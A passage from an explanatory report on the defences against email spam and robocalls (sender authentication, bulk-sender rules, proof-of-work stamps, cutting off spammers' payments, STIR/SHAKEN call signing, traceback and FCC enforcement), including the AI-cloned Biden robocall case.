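| DMARC | Fail, because the reader sees bank.example | Pass, because the domains match |

DMARC stops a fraudster from forging someone else's domain in the sender's address, provided the receiving server acts on the result. It doesn't stop mail from a lookalike domain, because the fraudster owns that domain. Herr and Levine (2025), in *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, state that the method does not deal with similar-looking domains or with a false display name, such as "Your Bank" in front of an unrelated address. A pass means only that the domain's owner authorised the use of the domain, so a spammer who impersonates nobody can pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC just as easily.

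Legitimate mail can also fail these checks. If a university forwards mail sent to a graduate's old address, the message arrives from the university's computer, which is not on the original sender's SPF list. A mailing list that adds a footer may invalidate the DKIM signature. Partly for this reason, Herr and Levine let the receiving server disregard the domain owner's request.

### Why authentication needs reputation

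A verified domain name helps a mail provider only if the provider keeps a record of how the domain's owner has behaved. When a message passes DMARC, the provider can add any complaints about it to that record. Herr and Levine say a message that fails should not count against the domain, so a bank does not suffer for a fraudster's forgeries. Kitterman (2014), in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*, expects a domain's reputation to be more accurate than an IP address's, because domains tend to change less over time.

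This kind of record works even when no two messages are alike. Suppose a spammer uses AI to write 10,000 different emails and sends them all from one domain. If 200 recipients press "report spam", the domain's complaint rate is 2%, twenty times the 0.1% that Google tells senders to stay below.

A spammer whose domain has drawn complaints can register another, but the new domain has no good record. Google limits how much mail it accepts from each domain and IP address. It advises senders to start with small volumes and increase them slowly, because it may slow or refuse a sudden surge from an unfamiliar sender. Replacing a domain therefore takes time as well as a registration fee. Breaking into somebody else's account is quicker, because mail from a real company's server passes the authentication checks and benefits from that company's reputation.

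Reputation is much less useful when honest people write only once. Most citizens who comment on a proposed regulation have never commented before, and an agency cannot ask them to build a reputation by gradually sending more comments.

### The bulk-sender rules

Google began to require some form of authentication for mail to Gmail in 2022. Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, reports that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching users then fell by 75%. The same announcement, which Yahoo supported, set out stricter rules for bulk senders from February 2024. At Google these are senders of about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. They must:

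- set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC, with a "From" domain that matches at least one of the first two (the DMARC policy may be to do nothing about failures);
- let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click, and act on it within two days;
- keep spam complaints below 0.3% of messages, and preferably below 0.1%.

Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* adds that a domain that reaches 5,000 messages once is permanently a bulk sender. Mail that fails authentication may bounce or go to the spam folder. A spam complaint rate above 0.3% makes delivery worse but does not trigger an automatic block. The sender also cannot get Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below the limit for seven days in a row. Yahoo sets no exact threshold for bulk senders. According to Mailgun, which provides email services to businesses, Yahoo product director Marcel Becker thinks anyone who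 regularly sends mass mail should count as one.

Microsoft followed in May 2025 for Outlook.com and its other consumer services, also with a threshold of 5,000 messages a day. BetaNews' *Microsoft cracks down on bulk email with strict new Outlook rules* (2025) reports that mail that failed the requirements would bounce, where previously it might have gone to the junk folder. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com*, its guidance for senders whose mail has bounced, requires both SPF and DKIM to pass and gives no complaint limit.

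Senders reacted quickly. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* counts 2.5 million domains that adopted authentication or DMARC in the first sixty days of 2024. Valimail sells authentication services, but it also reports Google's own results for the year. Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages, a 65% drop, and 50% more bulk senders followed good practice.

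None of these figures measures spam. Unauthenticated mail includes newsletters from careless but honest companies, and a spammer who sets up all three checks counts as an improvement. The reduction of 265 billion is only about 18 times the nearly 15 billion unwanted messages that Kumaran says Gmail blocks each day. The rules probably made forgery harder and sender reputation more reliable, but the published results do not show how much less spam people received.

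Enforcement has since become stricter, but the requirements have barely changed. In November 2025 Google announced that it would temporarily or permanently reject more of the mail that failed them, and Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) noted that the requirements were the same as before. In August 2026 Google's list of updates to its requirements still had only one entry, from December 2023, about encrypted connections. Google does expect to eventually require the "From" domain to match both SPF and DKIM.

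DMARC joined the Standards Track, the IETF's path to becoming a formal internet standard, on 20 May 2026. *IETF publishes updated DMARC specification* (2026) lists the changes, including a way for domain owners to specify how servers should treat mail from subdomains that do not exist. DMARC still does not cover lookalike domains.

### Why the rules took twenty years

The FTC called for authentication in 2004, and SPF was available by 2006, but Google and Yahoo did not require the full set of checks until 2024. The most likely reason is that neither email providers nor senders gained much by moving first. A provider that rejected unauthenticated mail in 2006 would have lost a lot of legitimate mail, and its users would have blamed it. As long as providers accepted unauthenticated mail, companies had little reason to spend money on authentication. The FTC had held a government requirement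 in reserve that could have broken the deadlock, but the government never imposed it.

Google and Yahoo got senders to authenticate their email by imposing the requirements together and starting with the largest senders. A business could hardly stop emailing its customers at both companies, and one that sends 5,000 emails a day can usually find somebody to change its DNS settings. Google also tightened enforcement gradually. At first it returned temporary errors that named the missing requirement, which gave honest senders time to fix the problem. In Mailgun's survey, 37% of senders had not heard of the new rules, but most bulk senders had.

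The rules also avoid the problem of identifying spammers, which defeated the do-not-email list. Punishing a spammer under the CAN-SPAM Act requires finding out who they are, whereas Google can refuse a message until the sender proves its identity.

### A few companies decide who can send mail

This power comes from size. In 2004 the FTC needed information from seven providers to cover just over half of the consumer email market. Gmail alone now has more than 2.5 billion active users, according to tech360.tv, so anyone who sends newsletters has little choice but to meet the conditions Google sets.

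The bulk-sender rules are public and rely on open standards that any sender can adopt, so they are more predictable than a blocklist whose operator gives no reasons. The complaint limit is harder on honest senders. A charity that sends 5,000 messages a day reaches the 0.3% limit with fifteen complaints. People press "report spam" when they receive a fraud, but also when they have forgotten signing up or dislike the charity's politics.

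Providers also make mistakes, and an organisation that meets every published requirement can still have its newsletter sent to the spam folder. In March 2026 Microsoft acknowledged on its support site for senders that a fault might cause it to reject mail from certain IP addresses more often than usual, and asked those affected to keep submitting tickets. Google does not accept requests from other email providers to exempt their mail from filtering, nor does it promise that their messages will get through.

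## Charging for email and cutting off spammers' income

Filters and sender checks try to stop spam from arriving. Another approach is to make spam unprofitable, by making it more expensive to send or by cutting off the money it brings in. Proposals to make sending more expensive are older than the green card posts. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor, two computer scientists at IBM, made one in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), after one of them came back from a short holiday to 241 messages. They proposed that senders should have to spend a little computing time on every email. They preferred this to charging money because they didn't want a note to a friend to cost as much as a postage stamp.

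### A puzzle for every message

The scheme requires the sender's computer to solve a small puzzle for each message and each recipient. The puzzle must be fairly hard to solve but very easy to check, and solving many at once must not reduce the work needed for each.

Dwork and Naor's simplest puzzle is to find a square root in arithmetic that keeps only remainders. With small numbers, the puzzle might be to find a number whose square leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. Someone who tries 1, 2, 3 and so on will find that 6 works, because 36 is 23 plus 13. Dwork and Naor suggested replacing 23 with a prime number about 300 digits long. No known method could then find the root in fewer than about a thousand multiplications, but checking it would take only one.

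The proposal also allowed for honest bulk mail. With a suitable puzzle, a central authority could hold a secret shortcut for solving it and sell cheap solutions to bulk senders such as conference organisers. People could also list friends whose messages needed no puzzle.

Adam Back, a cryptographer who had not heard of this work, proposed a simpler version in 1997 that needed no central authority. Back (2002), in *Hashcash*, describes how it uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of ones and zeros that nobody can predict without running the function. The sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the date and an arbitrary number, and runs the result through the function. It keeps changing the number until the output starts with enough zeros, and the text that produced this output serves as the email's stamp. Each extra zero doubles the average number of tries, so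 twenty zeros take about a million. The recipient's computer checks the stamp by running the function once. Each stamp works for only one address, and the recipient keeps a list of used stamps so that nobody can use one twice.

An email stamp costs the same whatever the message says, so a spammer who uses AI to write a million different messages still needs a million stamps.

### How long the puzzle would have to take

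In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton worked out how hard the puzzle would have to be, starting from the amount of legitimate email. People were sending about 72 billion emails a day, of which 65% were spam. The remaining 25 billion, divided among 260 million computers, came to roughly 100 each. About 40% of these were mailing-list traffic, which Laurie and Clayton exempted because a list could hardly solve a puzzle for every subscriber. That left about 60 emails per computer per day.

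They then considered a spammer who buys computers. Each computer cost about $1 a day for hardware, electricity and internet access, and the spammer wanted another $1 a day in profit. Spammers at the time charged advertisers about 0.005 cents per message, so each computer had to send 40,000 messages a day to earn that $2. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a puzzle that took just over two seconds per message would be enough to make the business unattractive.

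But spammers had once charged 0.1 cents a message, and Laurie and Clayton thought advertisers could afford that price again. If 0.003% of recipients bought something, the advertiser would spend $33.33 on spam for each sale, and a mortgage lead was worth $50. At the higher price, a spammer needs to send only 2,000 messages a day from each computer. Preventing that would require a puzzle that takes the computer 43 seconds to solve for each message.

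But most spammers hijacked other people's computers, so they paid for neither the machines nor the electricity. A puzzle works against them only by limiting how many messages each machine can send. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million machines, and aimed for one spam per 100 legitimate emails. That target allows 250 million spams a day, or 250 per machine, so each puzzle must take 346 seconds to solve.

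To see whom such puzzles would hurt, they looked at one day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider.

| | Spammer buys computers | Spammers hijack a million computers |
|---|---|---|
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Most spam each computer can send | 2,000 a day | 250 a day |
| Limit compared with average legitimate use | 8 times as high | 4 times as high |
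| Customers who send too much in a day | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Customers who send too much in an hour | 5% | 13% |

In the first column, 2,000 is 33 times the average of 60, but Laurie and Clayton reduced this to 8 because a spammer would buy machines that solved the puzzle up to four times as fast as other people's. The hourly figures are worse than the daily ones because a hijacked computer can run all night, while many people switch their machine on only to send a batch of emails.

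A stricter target of one spam message per thousand legitimate ones would require a computer to spend nearly an hour solving a puzzle for each email. The average computer could then send only 25 of its 60 daily emails.

The result depends heavily on the number of hijacked machines. If spammers had only 100,000, a puzzle that took about 35 seconds to solve would meet the original target. But a figure of a million machines was probably not too high. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) reports that a single blocklist in 2008 held 4 to 6 million addresses that had sent spam.

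Charging real money would have been expensive. In a talk about the paper, Laurie and Clayton calculated that one cent per email would come to $91 billion a year. A spammer who had hijacked a computer could presumably have spent its owner's stamps too.

### Replies to Laurie and Clayton

Back answered on a cryptography mailing list that senders should need a stamp only when they write to someone for the first time. Most email is probably between people who already know each other, so honest users could tolerate a much harder puzzle. But Back conceded that online shops, which constantly write to new customers, were a problem for the whole approach. He also expected more targeted spam to continue, since companies still send plenty of junk mail even though it costs far more to print and post. Laurie replied that such exceptions might change the calculation but added many complications, and that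 the puzzle alone could not be a complete solution.

Liu gives a more developed reply in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007), which varies the puzzle's difficulty with the sender's reputation. New senders get a hard puzzle, which becomes easy after they send several legitimate emails and hard again as soon as somebody detects spam. Liu cites the email security company CipherTrust, which found that about 30% of email came from addresses it had not seen before and that more than 95% of this email was malicious. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, would instead require the puzzle only for messages that look like spam.

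Both schemes could spare most honest senders, but they do so by relying on the reputation systems and filters that the puzzle was supposed to replace. A provider that knows a sender is a spammer can just refuse the mail. The puzzle is more useful for senders with no reputation, because it gives them a way to get a message through. Back was already using Hashcash similarly, as a reason for filters to treat a message more leniently.

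In 2009 a post on Shostack + Friends Blog, *Will Proof-of-Work Die a Green Death?*, said its author had never seen a full refutation of Laurie and Clayton. Microsoft had developed a version of proof of work called Penny Black, and Clayton, in *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, recalls Bill Gates claiming in 2004 that the industry would deal with spam within months. According to the cryptocurrency site Nakamoto, the large email providers' filters and reputation systems made Hashcash unnecessary, and its puzzle became a forerunner of the one in Bitcoin. A fee or delay for people who comment on regulations would be difficult to set for the same reason, because it would have to deter campaigns without deterring individual citizens.

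### What 350 million messages earned

Laurie and Clayton had to rely on a few cases in newspapers to estimate how often people bought from spam. Kanich and colleagues, a team at the University of California and the International Computer Science Institute, measured the rate by infiltrating Storm, one of the largest botnets of the time. They had not planned to infiltrate it. According to ;login:'s *Interview with Stefan Savage* (2011), they were following links in spam when Storm's operators, who had begun to profile visitors to their sites, hit the team's machine with a flood of junk traffic.

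Storm had three layers. A few master servers held the spam text and address lists. Tens of thousands of hijacked PCs sent the spam. Other hijacked PCs sat between these two layers, passing orders down and reports back up. Storm's software automatically gave this middle role to any infected computer that could accept connections from outside, so the researchers infected eight of their own computers to fill it.

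Their software then changed the instructions that came through, replacing the links in the spam with links to websites the researchers had built, including a near-perfect copy of Storm's online pharmacy. Visitors could fill a shopping basket, but anyone who clicked on "Checkout" got an error message. The researchers recorded the contents of the basket and never asked for a name or card number. The hijacked PCs would have sent the same amount of spam without the researchers' involvement, so the main effect on recipients was that some clicked through to a harmless site.

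Over 26 days in March and April 2008, the PCs tried to send 347,590,389 pharmacy emails with the altered links. Mail servers accepted about 82.7 million. The emails led to 10,522 visits to the site and 28 attempts to buy, or one attempt for every 12.4 million emails the PCs tried to send. All but one of the attempts were for "male enhancement" products.

The 28 baskets were worth $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million messages. A charge of one thousandth of a cent per email, or $10 per million, would have exceeded that revenue, but nobody had a way to collect it from hijacked PCs.

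Even without a charge for email, an affiliate who hired spammers to send the pharmacy emails would have lost money. Spammers for hire asked a little under $80 per million messages, ten times the revenue the emails brought in, and the affiliate would have kept only about half of that revenue. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's operators were probably sending the pharmacy spam for themselves and paying nobody for delivery. The team's computers had handled perhaps 1.5% of the botnet. Scaled up to the whole botnet, the pharmacy campaign would have brought in about $7,000 a day, or $3.5 million a year if it had run continuously.

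With only 28 sales, chance alone could easily put the true revenue anywhere from about $5 to $11 per million, and some of the buyers might have backed out or had their cards refused. Kanich and colleagues warned other researchers not to apply their rates to other campaigns. Still, the figures suggest that this kind of spam had a thin margin and that even a modest loss of income could hurt the spammers.

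### Following spam to the bank

*Click Trajectories* (2011), by a team with some of the same members, looked for the best place to cause such a loss. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010. They visited the websites, grouped those with similar pages, and identified 45 sales organisations behind the sites selling drugs, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. These organisations, called affiliate programmes, supply the online shop, the goods and the payment handling. The spammer only brings in customers, for a commission of 30% to 50%.

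The team then attempted 120 purchases, each with a different prepaid Visa card. The company that issued the cards could see which bank had requested each payment. Banks authorised 76 of the purchases, and 56 went through in full.

One purchase shows how many suppliers a single spam email could involve. On 27 October 2010 a botnet called Grum sent an advertisement for Viagra. Its link led to a web address registered nine days earlier with a Russian company. A computer in China directed visitors to another in Brazil, which displayed a shop called Pharmacy Express, part of an affiliate programme based in Russia. The payment page came from Turkey, and the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan. Ten days later the pills arrived from Chennai in India.

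A defender could try to break this chain at almost any point, but most suppliers were easy to replace. One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the web addresses in the spam, but a spammer could buy a new address elsewhere for under a dollar. Thousands of companies rented out web servers. Banks were much scarcer. The 76 authorised purchases went through only 13 banks, and three of them handled the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

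This percentage is weighted by the amount of spam and assumes that every shop in an affiliate programme used the same bank. The test purchases fit this assumption with two exceptions. In four months of further orders, many sellers switched banks, but only one bank was new to the study. Opening a new account took days or weeks because few banks wanted such customers.

### What happened when Visa and the brands acted

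When someone pays by card, the money passes from the customer's bank to the seller's bank through a network such as Visa. Both banks have agreed to the network's rules, so Visa can put pressure on a bank in Azerbaijan or Latvia even if local law allows the sale.

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes how Visa tightened those rules in June 2011. Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk, required more checks by banks that took them on, and raised its fines. Brand owners had meanwhile agreed on a procedure with the card networks in which a company buys a counterfeit of its own product and reports the sale. The network then traces the seller's bank and tells it to act.

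McCoy and colleagues tracked the results by placing 429 successful test orders with 40 affiliate programmes over about two years. They also obtained details of roughly 170 complaints. After nearly every complaint, the seller stopped using the account within 30 days. Sellers also abandon accounts for other reasons, so the researchers compared what happened next with and without a complaint.

| After a seller stopped using an account | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
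|---|---|---|
| Next order went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Next order went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

A complaint usually forced the seller to change banks but rarely put it out of business. The move was still expensive, because banks commonly withhold 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for three to six months in case customers demand refunds. A seller that loses its account may also lose this money, which could exceed $1 million.

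Pirated software was the exception. In November 2011 a major software manufacturer began complaining about every affiliate programme that sold its products, and then about each new account they opened. Within weeks several had shut down. One participant in a Russian-language forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era," using the trade's name for pirated software. A Latvian bank that some of the sellers used ran into difficulties around the same time, which may have added to the disruption. Two programmes survived by dropping the manufacturer's products and continuing to pirate other companies' software, since only a brand's owner could complain about it.

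Complaints against drug sellers were less systematic, and the sellers found more ways around them. Some phoned new customers or asked for a copy of their identity card, which made test purchases harder. These checks also drove away real buyers, and one spammer reported that only about 10% of orders were going through. Other sellers offered generic drugs instead of brands, or disguised what they were selling. In 2010 nearly 90% of the pharmacy payments carried the correct code for drugs. By mid-2012 about 70% carried a false one, such as the code for cosmetics or groceries. One software seller ran its payments through a car rental agency in Spain.

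Spammers felt the pressure. "Visa is burning us with napalm," one complained in March 2012. But McCoy and colleagues measured sellers' ability to take payments, not the volume of spam, so their results don't show that people received less of it. Some sellers may also have refused orders only because they recognised the researchers. And the new rules made it very hard for online pharmacies in general, presumably including honest ones, to get accounts.

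Sellers that lost their card payments tried money transfers, cash on delivery, PayPal and Bitcoin, without much success. Few people used Bitcoin in 2012, so its failure then is weak evidence about whether it would work for sellers now. Park (2016) found in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* that cutting off payments could also restrict services that knock websites offline for a fee.

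### Which floods depend on a payment

Action against the banks worked as well as it did because the sellers needed card payments from thousands of strangers, and because anyone could find out where the money went by buying something. Even some email spam doesn't need victims to pay through a bank. Storm also sent emails that invited people to view an electronic postcard and then tried to infect their computers. In the first of these campaigns, 316 people ran the researchers' harmless substitute for the malware after 83.7 million emails, about 47 times the pharmacy's rate of sales per email.

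Influence campaigns are even harder to stop by cutting off income, because their messages only need to be counted to have an effect. They don't depend on card payments, so card networks have no payments to block and a test purchase would reveal nothing.

Somebody may still be paying for the work. For *Dirty Jobs*, Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues used more than seven years of records from Freelancer.com to study people hired to create accounts and do similar jobs for abusers of online services. In the 2017 net neutrality case, the money went to lead generators. But a client's payment to a contractor is a single ordinary business payment, which a bank has no reason to question. An investigator who can demand a company's records might find it, but usually long after the comments have arrived. Software that writes the comments also leaves fewer people to pay, and someone with a chatbot and a list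 of names may not need a contractor.

A payment also does not prove wrongdoing. Companies and charities may lawfully pay staff to organise a mass comment campaign, as long as the people named on the comments agreed to take part. An investigator who finds the contractor can at least ask for evidence that those people agreed, which the text of a comment cannot provide.

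## Robocalls and the effort to verify callers

A telephone company, or carrier, has even less to examine than an agency reading public comments. An email provider can scan a message before delivering it, but a call has no content until somebody answers, and by then it has already interrupted them. Before somebody answers, the carrier knows little more than the number the caller claims to be using, the number dialed, and which other carrier passed the call on.

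Callers can easily fake their number, because internet calling software lets them enter any caller ID. A fraudster can show a bank's number, or one with the victim's area code. The law can't ban this practice, called spoofing, outright, because honest callers do it too. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) gives the examples of a doctor who calls from a personal phone but displays the office number, and a domestic violence shelter that hides its number.

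Carriers also had a legal reason not to block junk calls. As common carriers, they had to connect calls without choosing among them. For decades the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates them, treated blocking as a breach of that duty. In 2015 it confirmed that carriers could block unwanted calls for customers who asked. In 2017 it let them block calls from numbers that could not be genuine, and in 2019 it let them block suspected robocalls by default, provided customers could opt out. Email providers had been filtering spam for well over a decade by then.

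A robocall is a call from an automatic dialler or one that plays a recorded or artificial voice. Many are welcome, such as a school's notice of a snow closure, so even a carrier that could recognise every robocall would have to decide which ones to block. Blocking the wrong call could be fatal. A carrier may block a 911 call only if it has no doubt that the call is unlawful, under rules summarised in the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor; Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026).

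### Laws that honest callers obey

Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act in December 1991. It requires consent for automated or prerecorded calls to mobile phones, except in emergencies, and for prerecorded advertisements to home landlines. It places few restrictions on other prerecorded calls to landlines, including most political ones.

The National Do Not Call Registry followed in 2003. Telemarketers may not call a listed number to advertise unless they have the person's written consent or an existing business relationship with them. The FTC, which runs the registry, says it held more than 258 million numbers by the end of September 2025. When the agency considered a similar list for email, it feared the list would give spammers a directory of working addresses. A list of telephone numbers carries less of that risk, because an automatic dialler can try every possible number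 anyway.

The registry deters companies that have a reputation to protect, but fraudsters ignore it. As honest firms stopped calling, a larger share of the remaining sales calls presumably came from people who were breaking the law. The Truth in Caller ID Act, which became law in December 2010, banned spoofing with intent to defraud or cause harm, but complaints still kept growing. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that complaints to the FTC about illegal robocalls peaked in the 2017 financial year, fourteen years after the registry opened.

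### What a carrier signs

In December 2019 Congress passed the TRACED Act, which made carriers responsible for vouching for their callers. It gave them until 30 June 2021 to adopt a system called STIR/SHAKEN on the parts of their networks that use internet technology. A signed call goes through these steps:

1. The caller's carrier checks what it knows about the customer and about the number on the caller ID.
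2. It attaches a short record to the call, containing the carrier's name, the caller's number and a grade of A, B or C, known as the attestation level. It signs the record with a secret key.
3. The record travels with the call through any carriers in between.
4. The recipient's carrier uses a public key to check that the record is genuine. It can then take the grade into account when deciding whether to connect the call, label it as likely spam or block it.

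Only carriers with a valid certificate can sign, and an industry body can withdraw a carrier's right to obtain one.

The table explains each grade and gives figures from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TransNexus sells call-signing software and collects data from hundreds of carriers that use its products.

| Level | What the signing carrier asserts | Share of calls received | Robocalls among them |
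|---|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | It knows the customer but has not verified the link to the number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | It has no relationship with the caller, for example because the call came from abroad | 8.0% | 7.8% |

A C-level call is about five times as likely to be a robocall as an A-level one, but the grades would make a poor filter by themselves. A carrier that blocked every C-level call would block about twelve other calls for each robocall it stopped. It would also miss many robocalls, because A-level calls are so numerous that they account for about 39% of the robocalls in the table.

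As with email authentication, a valid signature doesn't show that the caller is honest. A fraudster who rents a telephone number under a company name can qualify for an A-level attestation.

### Old lines and careless carriers

A call loses its signature if any part of its route runs over older lines that aren't internet-based. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025) warns that carriers may then wrongly block or label legitimate calls.

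Early in 2025 it cited an estimate that 42.8% of calls arrived with a signature. By August 2026, five years after the deadline, the figure was still only 54.8%, the highest TransNexus had seen. Some signatures may be lost deliberately. In its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, TransNexus suspects that some carriers send calls over old lines to "launder their identity".

A worse problem is that many signatures are wrong. The FCC's 2026 proposal collects evidence from several companies and trade groups:

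- Numeracle, which verifies callers' identities, reported that 48% of illegal calls had an A.
- The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally used the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or a B.
- Transaction Network Services, which analyses calls for carriers, looked at calls from invalid numbers in the first half of 2025. Certain large carriers had given an A to about 8% of theirs, and smaller carriers had given one to 57%.

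These companies mostly sell remedies for the problem, but their figures all support the same conclusion. In a later report, the same analytics firm, now usually called TNS, also blames SIM boxes, machines full of ordinary SIM cards that make a bulk caller look like many mobile customers.

Some wrong grades are honest mistakes. A business may get its numbers from one carrier and place its calls through another, and the second carrier can't easily check that the numbers belong to the business. Or a carrier may sell service to a reseller, who sells it to another reseller, so the carrier signing the call doesn't know who the caller is.

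But carriers also have a motive to grade callers generously. As Numeracle told the FCC, "Originating carriers are compensated based on traffic volume, not traffic integrity." Under STIR/SHAKEN, a company that the caller pays does the grading, whereas with email the company that judges the sender is the one whose users will complain about spam. Congress imposed on telephone carriers the kind of requirement that the FTC once held in reserve for email. The requirement got the technology installed much faster but did not get carriers to use it carefully.

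### Tracing a call and cutting off a carrier

Investigators can still follow a call's route when the caller has faked the number. The TRACED Act formalized this process, called traceback, and a private body called the Industry Traceback Group runs it under FCC oversight. The group starts by asking the carrier that delivered the suspicious call which carrier handed it over. It then asks that carrier the same question, and continues until it reaches the carrier whose customer made the call. A signature can shorten the search because it identifies the carrier that signed the call.

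Traceback works regardless of what the caller says or how. But it is slow, and millions of calls may go out before anyone traces one. The Congressional Research Service cites research suggesting that a large share of illegal robocalls, perhaps most, start overseas, where US agencies have little power.

Scam calls may continue even after a successful traceback. The National Consumer Law Center told the FCC about SK Teleco, a carrier that tracebacks had repeatedly identified as a source of scam calls. The carriers that received its traffic knew about the tracebacks but kept connecting the calls.

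The FCC has a stronger tool in the Robocall Mitigation Database, which opened in April 2021. Every carrier must file a plan there for keeping illegal calls off its network, and carriers may accept calls directly only from others in the database. If the FCC removes a carrier's filing, that carrier can no longer send calls to US networks. This makes the database a chokepoint, like the few banks that handled payments for spam-advertised shops.

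In August 2025 the FCC removed 185 carriers from its database, and then more than 1,200 others. The FCC (2025) said it removed the larger group for failing to keep their filings accurate, so the number is a better measure of neglected paperwork than of scam calls stopped. Still, the removals were large for a database that now holds just over 11,000 filings.

Most of the illegal traffic may come through far fewer companies. ZipDX, a conferencing company that studies robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed. But a shady carrier's owners can file again under another name, which makes the carrier easier to replace than a bank willing to take high-risk customers.

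### The auto-warranty calls

The FCC's clearest success was against a single operation, a network of companies that had been selling vehicle service contracts through recorded calls about car warranties since at least 2018. Two central figures, Roy Cox and Aaron Jones, were already banned from telemarketing for life. The FCC (2023) counted more than five billion calls to over 500 million numbers in three months of 2021. The callers used more than a million different caller IDs, an average of roughly 55 calls per caller ID each day, so a carrier that blocked individual numbers after complaints could never have kept up.

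On 7 July 2022 the FCC (2022) told certain carriers to stop carrying the group's traffic and allowed the rest to block it. On 21 July the FCC (2022) ordered every US carrier to block it. The agency says the warranty calls then fell by 99%. Robokiller, which sells call blocking, traces the steep decline to 7 July in its *2022 car warranty call trends*, so much of the effect may have come before the order to all carriers.

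The annual number of robocalls to Americans, however, stayed between about 50 billion and 55 billion for the five years to 2025, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*. The Congressional Research Service describes a pattern in which volume falls after a crackdown and recovers as callers find ways around it. Email spam followed the same pattern after McColo went offline. Cutting off the warranty calls removed one very large nuisance, but other callers could still get onto the network.

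### Fines that go uncollected

In August 2023 the FCC fined the warranty group $299,997,000, or just under six cents per call. It was the agency's largest robocall penalty to that date. The group had not replied when the agency proposed the fine seven months earlier, which suggested it might not pay.

The FCC cannot sue to collect a fine. It has to refer the case to the Justice Department, which may be unable to find the offender or may have more urgent work. The department actively pursued two of nine cases that the FCC referred between January 2018 and November 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. By the end of 2023, neither agency had collected any of the penalties imposed that year, including the one against the warranty group.

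Earlier counts were no better. Harton (2019), in *Robocallers Fined $208 Million by FCC*, cites a Wall Street Journal finding that the FCC had collected $6,790 from about four years of fines, or roughly $33 for every million dollars imposed. *Report Says Most Robocall-Related Fines Are Not Being Paid* (In Compliance Magazine) cites a broader count from the same newspaper, which found that the government had collected about $121 million, or 8%, of the $1.5 billion in penalties since 2004, through FTC cases. Orrick puts total collections since the registry began at nearly $400 million by early 2026.

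A larger judgment doesn't help if the defendant no longer has the money to pay it. In 2024 the Justice Department settled with a company that had helped place billions of illegal calls. The settlement included a $10 million penalty, but the government suspended payment because the company could not afford it.

Collecting fines may now take longer. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that the FCC can impose fines, but that the party fined must have the option of a jury trial before the government enforces payment. Most cases already stalled at the Justice Department, and Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ’s Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) predicts that the ruling will make the department more important.

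### The cloned Biden call

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It urged them to skip the primary and save their vote for November. A political consultant, Steve Kramer, had commissioned the AI-generated recording. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

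The carrier Lingo Telecom transmitted the calls and gave 3,978 of them an A, which certified the spoofed number as genuine under the system meant to expose spoofing. Lingo had relied on its customer's assurance that the caller was entitled to use the numbers.

Lingo agreed in August 2024 to pay $1 million. A month later the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act for the false caller ID, so the penalty did not depend on the use of AI. New Hampshire prosecuted him on 22 charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Kramer admitted arranging the calls but argued that the primary was not a real election, because the national party had refused to recognise it. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of every charge. Because of that defence, the verdict is weak evidence of how a court would treat a cloned voice in an ordinary election.

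On 8 February 2024, within three weeks of the Biden call, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the 1991 act, so callers who use them need the same consent as callers who play a recording. The ruling changed little for recorded messages such as the Biden call, which the act already covered whether a person or software had produced the voice. It matters more for software that holds a live conversation, because a caller might otherwise have claimed that the voice was neither recorded nor artificial.

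AI voices don't defeat signatures, traceback or the database, because none of these depends on what the caller says. But they threaten services that recognise a campaign by comparing its voicemail recordings, since software can word each message differently. They may also make fraud cheaper in a way that carriers cannot see. Scammers can now use a program to talk to the people who respond, which once took a room full of people.

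### Call volumes and complaints through 2026

The usual source for call volumes is YouMail, a call-blocking app company that estimates the national total each month. It estimated 52.8 billion robocalls in 2024 and 52.5 billion in 2025. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 3.8 Billion Robocalls in February* (2026) reports 14% fewer calls than in February 2025. But the monthly total rose to 4.25 billion in June, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026), and to 4.35 billion in July, the highest in a year. Telemarketing and suspected scams made up 49% of the July calls, according to ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026). The rest included reminders and notices that people may have wanted.

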